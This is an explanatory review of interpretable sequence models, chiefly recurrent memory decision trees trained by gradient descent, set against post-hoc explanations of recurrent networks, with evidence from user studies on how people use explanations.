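# Interpretable-by-design sequence models compared with post-hoc explanation of recurrent networks

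## Hidden state, decision trees and the meaning of explanation

Sequence models are machine-learning models that read data in order, such as hourly blood-pressure readings or the words of a sentence, and make predictions from what they have read so far. Most of those in wide use are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers, called weights, that mean little to a person individually. This is a practical problem in a hospital or a court, where someone has to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

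Some researchers build models that are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the computation itself, for example as a short set of if-then tests. Others train an opaque network and explain it afterwards with a separate procedure, so these explanations are called post-hoc.

### Windows and hidden states

Marton and Schneider (2025), in *Decision Trees That Remember*, tested a decision tree with a memory on a small artificial task that requires using past inputs. The model receives one number per time step. The first lies between −0.5 and 0.5, followed by several values close to zero and then a trigger, the value 1. At the trigger the model must output the sign of the first number, and at every other step it must output 0. One version of this delayed-sign task had five near-zero values before the trigger, and another varied the delay from three to seven steps.

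Any ordinary predictor can work on sequences if it receives a window of the last L values as a flat list of inputs, but it cannot use any earlier values. Suppose two sequences differ only in their first number, +0.3 in one and −0.3 in the other, and this number lies more than L steps before the trigger. When the trigger arrives, both windows hold the same values, so the model gives the same output for both, and one of the two answers is wrong. More training cannot fix this, and a wider window helps only until the delay exceeds its length. Marton and Schneider left window models out of their experiments because, for any fixed L, they could always choose a delay too long for the window.

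A recurrent network carries a hidden state instead, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

```
h_t = φ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step. W_x and W_h are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a squashing function, often tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Each number in h_t is a memory cell. Another formula turns h_t into the output. The network uses the same weights at every step, so information about the first input can remain in the hidden state for as long as the updates preserve it.

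Whether a recurrent network retains information about past inputs depends on its weights. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) analysed a single tanh cell that feeds back into itself with weight w. If w is between 0 and 1, the cell drifts back to zero once the input stops and loses the information. If w is greater than 1, the cell has two resting values, one positive and one negative, and settles at the one that matches its current sign. Inputs below a certain size cannot push it to the other value, however long they last, so the cell can hold one bit indefinitely.

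The difficulty is in training. The usual method, backpropagation through time, unrolls the network over the whole sequence and passes an error signal back through every step to calculate how each weight should change. Bengio and colleagues proved that when a network holds a bit robustly against noise, this signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The early input then has almost no influence on what the network learns. In their trials with the single cell, training rarely succeeded on long sequences.

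### Gates, linear recurrences and Transformers

Gates were a response to this problem. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that multiplies another number and so controls how much of it gets through. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate store c_t alongside the hidden state:

```
c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)
```

The forget gate f_t scales what is in the store, the input gate i_t scales the new candidate value c̃_t, and the output gate o_t controls how much of the store passes into the hidden state. When f_t is 1 and i_t is 0, the store doesn't change in that step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and uses one update gate to set the mix of old state and new candidate. In the delayed-sign task, gates that work well let the first number in and then keep the near-zero values out.

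State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent model, use a strictly linear update from one step to the next. This lets hardware process a whole training sequence in parallel, but the memory of a linear model always fades. *Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear unit with one that has two stable states. The task, similar to the delayed-sign one, was to remember the first number and ignore the noise that followed. Both networks succeeded over 100 steps. Over 300 steps, the two-state network had an error of 0.00 and the linear one had an error of 0.99, about what a model would score by always answering zero. The networks were shallow, and De Geeter and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper linear one might have learned the task.

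A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a record for every past item instead of a fixed-size recurrent state, so its memory grows with the sequence. At each step it computes attention weights, which set how much each record contributes. In the delayed-sign task, the first number stays available, and the attention weights have to pick it out when the trigger comes. Since a Transformer in practice accepts only a limited length of input, the argument about windows still applies to it, with a very large L.

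### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. This one, for an imaginary pump, has four test nodes:

```
temperature > 80?
├─ no:  pressure > 7?
│       ├─ no:  normal
│       └─ yes: check
└─ yes: pressure > 5?
        ├─ yes: alarm
        └─ no:  vibration > 0.3?
                ├─ no:  check
                └─ yes: alarm
```

Every test is an axis-aligned split, meaning that it compares one variable with one threshold. A test on a weighted sum of temperature and pressure would not be axis-aligned and would be harder to put into words. The splits are also hard, so each reading follows exactly one branch at each test. A reading of temperature 85, pressure 4 and vibration 0.1 goes through three tests and ends at "check", so its path length is three, while a reading from a cool pump goes through only two.

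A decision tree can be much larger than any single path through it. A full tree with six levels of tests has 63 tests, but each input meets only six. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "small enough to follow" can therefore describe either the path or the whole tree, so a person may easily follow one prediction and still be unable to take in the whole model.

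An ordinary decision tree has no memory, so on sequences it can use only the inputs inside a window. Marton and Schneider removed this limit by letting the tree's tests read memory cells and its leaves rewrite them. A tree of this kind solves the delayed-sign task.

### The same task in two memory cells

A recurrent network can also solve the task with very little. Two cells, p and q, both starting at 0, are enough:

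```
p_t = tanh(5 p_(t−1) + x_t)
q_t = tanh(2 p_(t−1) + 10 x_t − 7.5)
```

The output is 0 while q is negative, and the sign of p when q is positive. If the first number is −0.3, cell p goes to −0.29, then to −0.90, and then stays close to −1 through the near-zero inputs. Cell q also stays close to −1 until the trigger, when it rises to 0.46. Because p is still close to −1, the output is −1, which is correct. If the first number is +0.3, p settles near +1 and the output is +1. The network fails only when the first number is so small that the noise outweighs it.

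Few people would guess any of this from the weights. The 5 makes p hold a sign only because it is greater than 1 and sits inside a tanh; with 0.9 in its place, the formula would look much the same but the memory would fade. Replacing the 2 with any value from −2 to 2, including zero, gives the same answers, even though the 2 makes it look as if the stored sign helps to detect the trigger. Reversing the signs of a few weights gives an exactly equivalent network in which a negative p stands for a positive first number. To find out what the cells mean, a reader has to analyse how the whole system behaves over time.

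This network is tidy because its weights are round numbers chosen by hand, which training does not produce. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes a trained two-cell network with ten weights that picks out the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. To explain it, the researchers first rescaled the cells to get an equivalent network with simpler weights. They then divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the output follows a simple linear formula, and checked the regions one by one. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and they have not yet managed to explain one with 432. Their standard is strict, since they want to derive the network's accuracy from its structure, and a narrower question might need less work. Still, even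 a network with 432 weights is tiny compared with working sequence models.

### What an explanation can get right

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a practical test for distinguishing the two approaches. A model is interpretable by design if its readable parts are used to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. The pump tree passes because moving a threshold changes some predictions. A surrogate model, such as a tree trained afterwards to copy a network's predictions, fails because changing it does not affect the network.

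Passing this test is not enough to make a model understandable. Attention weights also lie on the path of the computation, and researchers treated them as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that reading. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same checks as any post-hoc method. They are replying to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favors readable models over explained black boxes.

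Those checks can measure different things. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with an example in which two variables, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, but the explanation is that it outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. The two agree on every case in the data, so fidelity is perfect even though the explanation uses the wrong variable. An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would reveal the error, but the data contain no such input.

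An explanation can hide the variables a model uses even when the variables it substitutes are imperfectly correlated with them, as real variables usually are. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced an explanation that mentioned neither. It relied on more acceptable variables, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and still matched the classifier on 98.2% of held-out cases. Forty-one law students each saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations of it. Of those who saw the classifier's own rules, 9.1% trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation that omitted race and gender. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very large. The students cared about the use of race and gender, which a plausible, high-fidelity explanation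 had hidden from them.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

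Simulatability is a property of the model itself. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decision trees are not automatically simulatable, and Lipton notes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps ordinary trees simulatable by capping their depth.

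In a sequence model, the work also grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over a seven-step sequence, a tree with six levels needs up to 42 comparisons, while the two-cell network above needs 14 evaluations of tanh, which anyone with a calculator can do in a few minutes. That network is therefore simulatable too, but its weights remain hard to interpret. Working through one sequence gives the answer for that sequence without revealing a rule that applies to others.

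*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supplying this missing rule. It defines a model as interpretable to a particular user if the user, reasoning in their own terms, reaches the same result as the model from the same input. On this definition, interpretability comes in degrees, depending on how many inputs the agreement covers, and a model may be interpretable to an engineer but not to a nurse. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to check one by one, so the user needs a compact description that covers many of them at once.

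An audit needs such a description too. An auditor, usually someone who did not build the model, checks whether it has a stated property, such as that race never affects a bail decision or that a near-zero input can never overwrite a stored sign. In a tree with a memory, the auditor can find the paths that write to the memory and read the thresholds along them. The sign property also holds for the two-cell network, but showing this requires solving for the steady input above which one of p's two resting values disappears, which is about 3. A high fidelity score would not show whether either property holds, because it averages over typical data and violations may be rare.

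## The argument for readable models and the evidence from human readers

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models should replace black boxes with post-hoc explanations wherever mistakes do serious harm, as in bail decisions or medical treatment. Jacovi and Goldberg were answering this position.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched its model on every input would make the model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation used alongside a model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust it or the model it explains. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs very closely may rely on different variables. People accept these problems because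 they believe black boxes predict better, but Rudin thinks that belief is often false when the data consist of meaningful features.

### When an explanation is partly wrong

The point about perfect copies holds only for explanations that are themselves predictors. Lipton describes other kinds. For example, a diagnostic network might come with a list of the past patients it treats as most similar to the current one. The list could not replace the network, but it could help a doctor who is used to reasoning from earlier cases.

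The step from 90% agreement to no trust at all is weaker. A hospital can run both the model and its surrogate on the same patient and withhold the explanation when their predictions differ. A poor explanation also doesn't make the model inaccurate, and anyone with known outcomes can measure its accuracy separately. The harder problem is that the model and surrogate can agree for different reasons.

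An imperfect explanation can also expose a fault. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of machine. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, also accept that a heatmap sometimes shows a network looking at the wrong part of a picture. But a heatmap that highlights the right part is much less informative. Rudin shows a photo of a husky for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

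Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how well explanations can reproduce a model's predictions, using 13 real tabular datasets and four kinds of black box. SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, did best. For each feature, they averaged the contributions at similar values to get a curve, then predicted new cases by adding up the values read from each curve. These sums reproduced about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs. For LIME, another common method, the figure was 54%, or 76% after they rescaled its curves.

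A sum of separate curves cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A doctor could use it to see how predicted risk rises with age, but not to find out whether a drug is dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys. An explanation that is only partly faithful to a model can answer only some questions about it, and in this case we know in advance that it cannot answer questions about interactions.

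### The right answer from the wrong variables

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, which did not have the formula, fitted a linear model to the scores of thousands of people. Race had a significant effect in that model after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

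Rudin and two co-authors later found that the COMPAS score seems to follow a curve with age. A model that is linear in age cannot fit that curve, and because race correlates with age in these data, a race term can absorb some of the error. Once they allowed for the curve, they found no evidence that COMPAS uses race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's explanation may therefore have included a variable that COMPAS never used. The explanation of Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail classifier had the opposite problem, since it left out race, which the classifier did use.

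This is the strongest part of Rudin's argument, although COMPAS is an unusual black box. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. Researchers who train a recurrent network can change one input while holding the rest fixed, and can inspect and alter the hidden state. The objection is strongest against explanations fitted only to a model's inputs and outputs.

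### Accuracy on tables and on raw sequences

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

```
male, aged 18 to 20                     → arrest within two years
otherwise, aged 21 to 23, 2 or 3 priors → arrest within two years
otherwise, more than 3 priors           → arrest within two years
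otherwise                               → no arrest
```

The two have similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, noticing problems in the data and fixing them.

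In broader experiments, Selbæk and Hammer scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, which learns one curve per feature directly from the outcomes, scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. The readable models were therefore slightly less accurate. Anyone who wants a readable sum of curves might as well fit it directly, as Rudin recommends, since extracting it from a black box gave no better accuracy.

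In all these cases the columns of the table were already meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm does affect accuracy for raw pixels and sound, and Rudin and Carlson suggest a neural network for raw time-series measurements.

Many sequences share properties with both tabular data and raw signals. Each number in a series of hourly blood-pressure readings has a clear meaning, but the useful feature may be a six-hour fall or the time since the last spike. A person has to construct that feature or the model has to learn it. Lipton mentions a clinical task on which linear models came close to the performance of recurrent networks only with heavily engineered inputs, and those inputs made the individual weights harder to understand.

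For raw data, Rudin proposes building readable parts into the network. An image classifier from Rudin's group compares patches of a photo with patches of training photos and adds up the similarities, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. Rudin and Carlson describe a network for brain recordings whose filters pick out frequency bands and spatial patterns, which researchers in that field already use. People can inspect the intermediate features of both networks, but the image classifier still relies on a learned measure of similarity that they cannot read. These examples make it plausible that an accurate sequence model could be partly readable, but they don't establish that it could be fully readable.

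### Several properties under one name

Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and depends on the field. Lipton goes further and argues that the word covers several properties that a model can have separately. One is simulatability, and another is decomposability, which means that every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. A third is algorithmic transparency, which concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, but they generally can't prove this for deep networks.

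A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with engineered inputs still has transparent training but loses decomposability. Even a weight on an ordinary variable can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. A tree with a memory could also be only partly readable if its thresholds were legible but nobody knew what the memory cell represented.

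Lipton also makes a good case for keeping post-hoc methods, since they can be applied to a model without making it less accurate. If doctors insist on a transparent model when an opaque one is better, patients may receive worse care. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are, which would show whether using a readable model would sacrifice any accuracy. Lipton is also wary of post-hoc explanations and compares them to those given in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has sometimes disguised discrimination.

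Some people who use readable models see no need for further checks. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine of them used only interpretable models, and when asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some answered that the model was interpretable. That is a fair answer to whether the rules are the ones the model uses, but it doesn't show that people draw the right conclusions from them.

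### What people do with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw it as a black box. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction, so that differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

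The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom saw no model. The rest guessed what their model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model guessed their model's predictions much more accurately than the others did, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

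The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this with another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the gap returned, and people who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. There was no significant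 difference among people who saw the warning.

These were lay people using a linear model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts or decision trees might give different results. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested experts, but only 12, all in dermatology. They used a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale" for skin, and then predicts from those scores. Each participant diagnosed ten images with a model that was right about 70% of them, and could change any concept score with a slider to see how the prediction changed.

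When participants used the sliders, they agreed with the model's original prediction 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but people may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same for participants who used the sliders (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

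Only 14 of the 93 slider changes altered the model's prediction. The changes often made the concept scores more accurate but not the prediction, so the model probably weighed the concepts differently than the doctors did. By Barbiero and colleagues' proposed definition, the model is therefore only partly interpretable to the doctors, even though every concept has a familiar name.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw concepts such as the total value of their hand. With an accurate model, the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0%, and with a less accurate one from 78.1% to 81.4%. Each group had only about 13 people, and the result just passed a lenient significance test. Players who changed the concept scores did not do significantly better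 than those who didn't.

### What people do with an explanation

Post-hoc explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, who accepted an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, more often when given explanations. The effect can be small. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutrally worded explanation, but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

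In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people were more likely to follow correct advice or override wrong advice when they were given explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from following correct advice more often. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

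Looking at the evidence may encourage more caution than reading an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more (a modest correlation of 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less. These correlations don't show whether using the explanations or evidence changed how much people relied on the AI.

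Explanations sometimes lead to better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably made them more accurate. According to the analysis, most of the potential benefit of explanations comes from helping people use information already in the text. The warning about unusual apartments worked similarly, by directing attention to the case itself.

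Whether a model is readable therefore depends on the reader and the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which let them design the three-bathroom apartment. Many participants had the same weights on the screen and still didn't correct for the problem. The researchers were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. With a recurrent tree, an auditor would be in the researchers' position and a nurse answering an alarm would be in the participants'. The nurse would also have to work out what the model had stored from earlier readings, whereas the participants could see all of an apartment's details at once.

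## Decision trees that read and write a memory

Marton and Schneider call their model a ReMeDe tree, short for "recurrent memory decision tree". Its tests can read the memory and its leaves can rewrite it.

The usual algorithms for learning trees cannot produce such a model. The best known, CART, grows a tree from the top down. It tries every variable and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes in the training data, and repeats the search within each branch. This requires a value for every variable in each training example, but a memory cell's values depend on what the tree writes, and the tree does not exist yet. The training data also contain no correct answers for the writes. In the delayed-sign task, they give the right output at the trigger, but not what the memory should have held in the steps before it.

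Recurrent networks have the same difficulty with their hidden state, and backpropagation through time overcomes it. Marton and Schneider also train their tree this way, which requires the tree to be a formula whose parameters can change gradually.

### A tree written as a sum

The formula comes from GradTree, a method for learning ordinary decision trees that Sascha Marton and three co-authors published in 2024. Marton's dissertation, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes it in detail. A GradTree has a fixed depth d and starts out full, with 2^d − 1 tests and 2^d leaves. Its output is a sum over all L leaves:

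```
output = v_1 · r_1 + v_2 · r_2 + … + v_L · r_L
```

Here v_l is the value stored at leaf l, and r_l is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Each r_l is a product with one factor for each test on the path to the leaf. A test's result s is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its factor is s for leaves on the "yes" side and 1 − s for leaves on the "no" side. In a tree with test a at the top, test b on its "yes" branch and test c on its "no" branch, the four products are a·b, a·(1 − b), (1 − a)·c and (1 − a)·(1 − c), and exactly one of them is 1 for any input. The sum therefore gives the value at the leaf that a person would reach by following the branches.

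Each test also has to choose a variable. GradTree gives the test a list of numbers, one per variable, then replaces the largest with 1 and the rest with 0. This one-hot list makes the split axis-aligned. The test keeps a separate threshold for every variable, although it uses only one at a time, because a good threshold for temperature is useless for pressure. If training switches a test from temperature to pressure and back, the old temperature threshold is still there.

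The result of a test on variable x_i with threshold τ_i is

```
s = round(σ(x_i − τ_i))
```

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and turns 0 into 0.5. Rounding the result gives 1 when x_i is above the threshold and 0 when it is below, as in any hard split.

### Gradients and the rounding step

Rounding makes training difficult. Suppose the variable is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The sigmoid of their difference, −0.1, is 0.475, which rounds to 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 raises the sigmoid to 0.478, which still rounds to 0, so the tree's output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

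GradTree solves this with the straight-through estimator. The tree rounds when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation skips the rounding, as if the test had returned 0.475. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.25, so an error signal can now reach the threshold. For a variable with the value 5, the slope would be only 0.011, so cases close to a threshold have the most influence on where it moves. The tree selects variables in a similar way, using a hard choice for the output and a smoother version for the gradient.

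The advantage is that the model is a hard tree throughout training. Many other methods train a tree with soft splits and harden it afterwards, which can make it less accurate. The disadvantage is that the gradient is computed for a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions.

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, criticise GradTree and similar methods for this mismatch. They argue that it hampers training, especially on large datasets or in reinforcement learning, where errors can build up over many training steps. Their own method encodes a hard tree exactly as a neural network, so for classification they train the same function they use. It was the most accurate of five methods on every classification dataset they tried, but the comparison did not include GradTree. It also gives up axis-aligned splits for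 tests on weighted sums of the inputs.

The straight-through estimator does well against the alternatives Marton tried, at least on small tables. Across 22 datasets with two classes, trees trained with it averaged 0.771 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. The average was 0.759 with a method that moves the choice of variable gradually closer to all-or-nothing during training, and 0.569 with one that relies on random sampling. None of these datasets were sequences. In a recurrent tree, the error signal may pass through rounded tests at many time steps, so the mismatch could matter more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

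### GradTree against greedily grown trees

Training all the tests together may have an advantage over CART, which never reconsiders a split. One of Marton's examples uses heart ultrasound data to predict whether patients survive for a year after a heart attack. The best single split is on a score for how well the heart wall moves, so CART puts that split at the top. GradTree splits first on whether there is fluid around the heart, then on the wall-motion score, with a different threshold in each branch. GradTree's F1 was 0.658 and CART's was 0.555, but both varied by about 0.11 between runs.

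The results over many datasets are more mixed:

| Datasets | GradTree, mean F1 | CART, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 smaller tables, two classes, tuned settings | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| 14 smaller tables, three or more classes, tuned settings | 0.699 | 0.722 |
| 19 harder tables, two classes, default settings | 0.725 | 0.749 |

In the first group, GradTree had the best score of the five methods on 13 datasets and CART on six. In the second group, CART had the best score on eight and GradTree on five. CART beat GradTree on 13 of the 19 datasets in the third group, which includes tables with hundreds of variables. Marton attributes GradTree's weaker results with many variables or classes to its number of parameters, since every test has a number and a threshold for each variable and every leaf has a number for each class.

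GradTree overfits less than CART. On the two-class tables, its score was 0.051 lower on test data than on training data, while CART's was 0.183 lower. The trees are similar in size, averaging 54 nodes for GradTree and 67 for CART on those tables after pruning. CART is much faster, taking under a second, while GradTree took 35 seconds on average.

A single GradTree is therefore a reasonable alternative to CART, and neither is clearly more accurate. Marton's best results on the harder tables came from GRANDE, a weighted combination of many gradient-trained trees, which averaged 0.793. But a person can't read a large set of trees the way they can read one.

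For a model with memory, it matters more that gradient training works at all, because CART cannot train such a model. Marton describes two weaknesses that a recurrent tree would inherit. A gradient can show that a test uses a poor variable, but not which variable would be better, so finding a good one takes trial and error. Training can also be unstable, because a change to the top test sends cases down different branches and may make everything learned below it useless. In a recurrent tree, changing what one leaf writes also alters the memory values that later tests receive.

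### Adding the memory

A ReMeDe tree treats its memory cells as extra input variables. At each step, the tests use the current input and the memory left over from the previous step, and they lead to one leaf. That leaf, j, holds a fixed output and a rule for updating the memory:

```
m_t = m_(t−1) + g_j · tanh(W_j x_t)
```

The memory m starts at zero. W_j is leaf j's table of weights, and g_j has a gate of 0 or 1 for each cell. When the gate is 0, the cell does not change. Each gate is a rounded sigmoid, so training again depends on the straight-through estimator.

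The gate of an LSTM is similar but can take any value between 0 and 1. If a forget gate settles at 0.98, a stored number shrinks to about 13% of its size after 100 steps. A ReMeDe tree with its gate closed keeps the number unchanged for any number of steps. The addition in the formula also helps training, because the error signal can pass from m_t back to m_(t−1) without shrinking. Marton and Schneider expect gating to help with long delays for the same reason it helps in recurrent networks.

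The update has other restrictions. It has no forget gate, so a leaf can erase a stored value only by adding the opposite amount. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, changing a cell from 0.99 to −0.99 takes at least two steps. The formula also has no constant term, so an input of exactly zero writes nothing. The tree therefore cannot count zeros unless it has another input to add, such as a column that always contains 1. Marton and Schneider leave more elaborate gates for future work.

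The ReMeDe paper describes its model as the first recurrent decision tree that feeds a continuous hidden state back into itself. Most of the earlier models it discusses are clearly different. A 2016 system for steering a camera, also called a recurrent decision tree, fed its previous outputs back in as inputs, so it still had a fixed window. A 2021 design used a tree that read the hidden state of an LSTM, which left the memory itself in an opaque network. The claim to be first is more doubtful given POETREE, an earlier tree for medical decisions that also carries a memory, although it trains with probabilistic splits. ReMeDe does seem to be new in training a hard, axis-aligned tree and its memory together.

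### Five synthetic tasks

Marton and Schneider tested the model on five tasks, with 10,000 artificial sequences for each. Four are versions of the delayed-sign task, in which the delay is either fixed or variable and the trigger arrives either in the same input channel as the first number or in a second channel. In the fifth task, the input is a series of blocks, each all 1s or all −1s, with zeros in between. During each block the model has to output the previous block's value, so it must repeatedly replace what it remembers.

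The trees had six levels of tests and five memory cells. The comparison model was an LSTM with two layers of 32 and 16 cells. For both, the researchers tuned only the learning rate, using 60 trials, and averaged the results of five training runs.

| Task | ReMeDe tree | LSTM | Naive baseline | Nodes in the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One channel, fixed delay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 22.2 |
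| 2. Two channels, fixed delay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 20.2 |
| 3. One channel, variable delay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 21.0 |
| 4. Two channels, variable delay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 23.0 |
| 5. Blocks of 1s and −1s | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.877 | 43.8 |

The naive baseline always gives the most common output for each position in the sequence. It scores so well because accuracy is the share of correct outputs over all time steps, and most of those outputs are zero. In the first task, a sequence has seven steps, and the right output is 0 for the first six. At the seventh, the baseline has an even chance of getting the sign right. It therefore averages 6.5 correct outputs out of 7, or 0.93, without any memory. With a variable delay, 0 is the most common output at every position, so the baseline is wrong only at the trigger. Its score of 0.889 matches eight correct outputs out of nine.

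An accuracy of 0.93 on the first task would therefore mean that a model had learned nothing about the first number. The scores of 1.000 are still impressive by this standard. An average must be at least 0.9995 to round to 1.000, so the trees gave the wrong sign at the trigger in at most about 0.35% of sequences on the first task. The results show that gradient descent can find a working memory for a hard tree, which was the purpose of the experiment. They can't show whether the tree or the LSTM is better, since both reached the maximum score on every task.

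Marton and Schneider removed redundant paths from the trees after training. The pruned trees are much smaller than a full tree of this depth, which has 127 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. A tree with about 22 nodes has ten or eleven tests, which a person could read in a few minutes. It is still bigger than necessary, because a tree with nine nodes can handle the first task almost perfectly.

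### A learned tree with one memory cell

Marton and Schneider show a tree of about that size, which they trained on the first task with a maximum depth of four and a single memory cell. From their description, it works like this:

```
memory < −0.23?
├─ yes: input > 0.5?
│       ├─ yes: output −1
│       └─ no:  output 0
└─ no:  input > 0.5?
        ├─ yes: output +1
        └─ no:  memory ≤ 0.13?
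                ├─ yes: output 0, add tanh(37.63 × input) to the memory
                └─ no:  output 0
```

Only one of the five leaves writes to the memory. To reach it, the memory must lie between −0.23 and 0.13 and the input must not be the trigger. The workshop version of the paper gives the values for a sequence that begins with −0.25:

| Step | Input | Memory before | Amount added | Memory after | Output |
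|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | tanh(−9.41) | −0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.99 | none | −0.99 | 0 |
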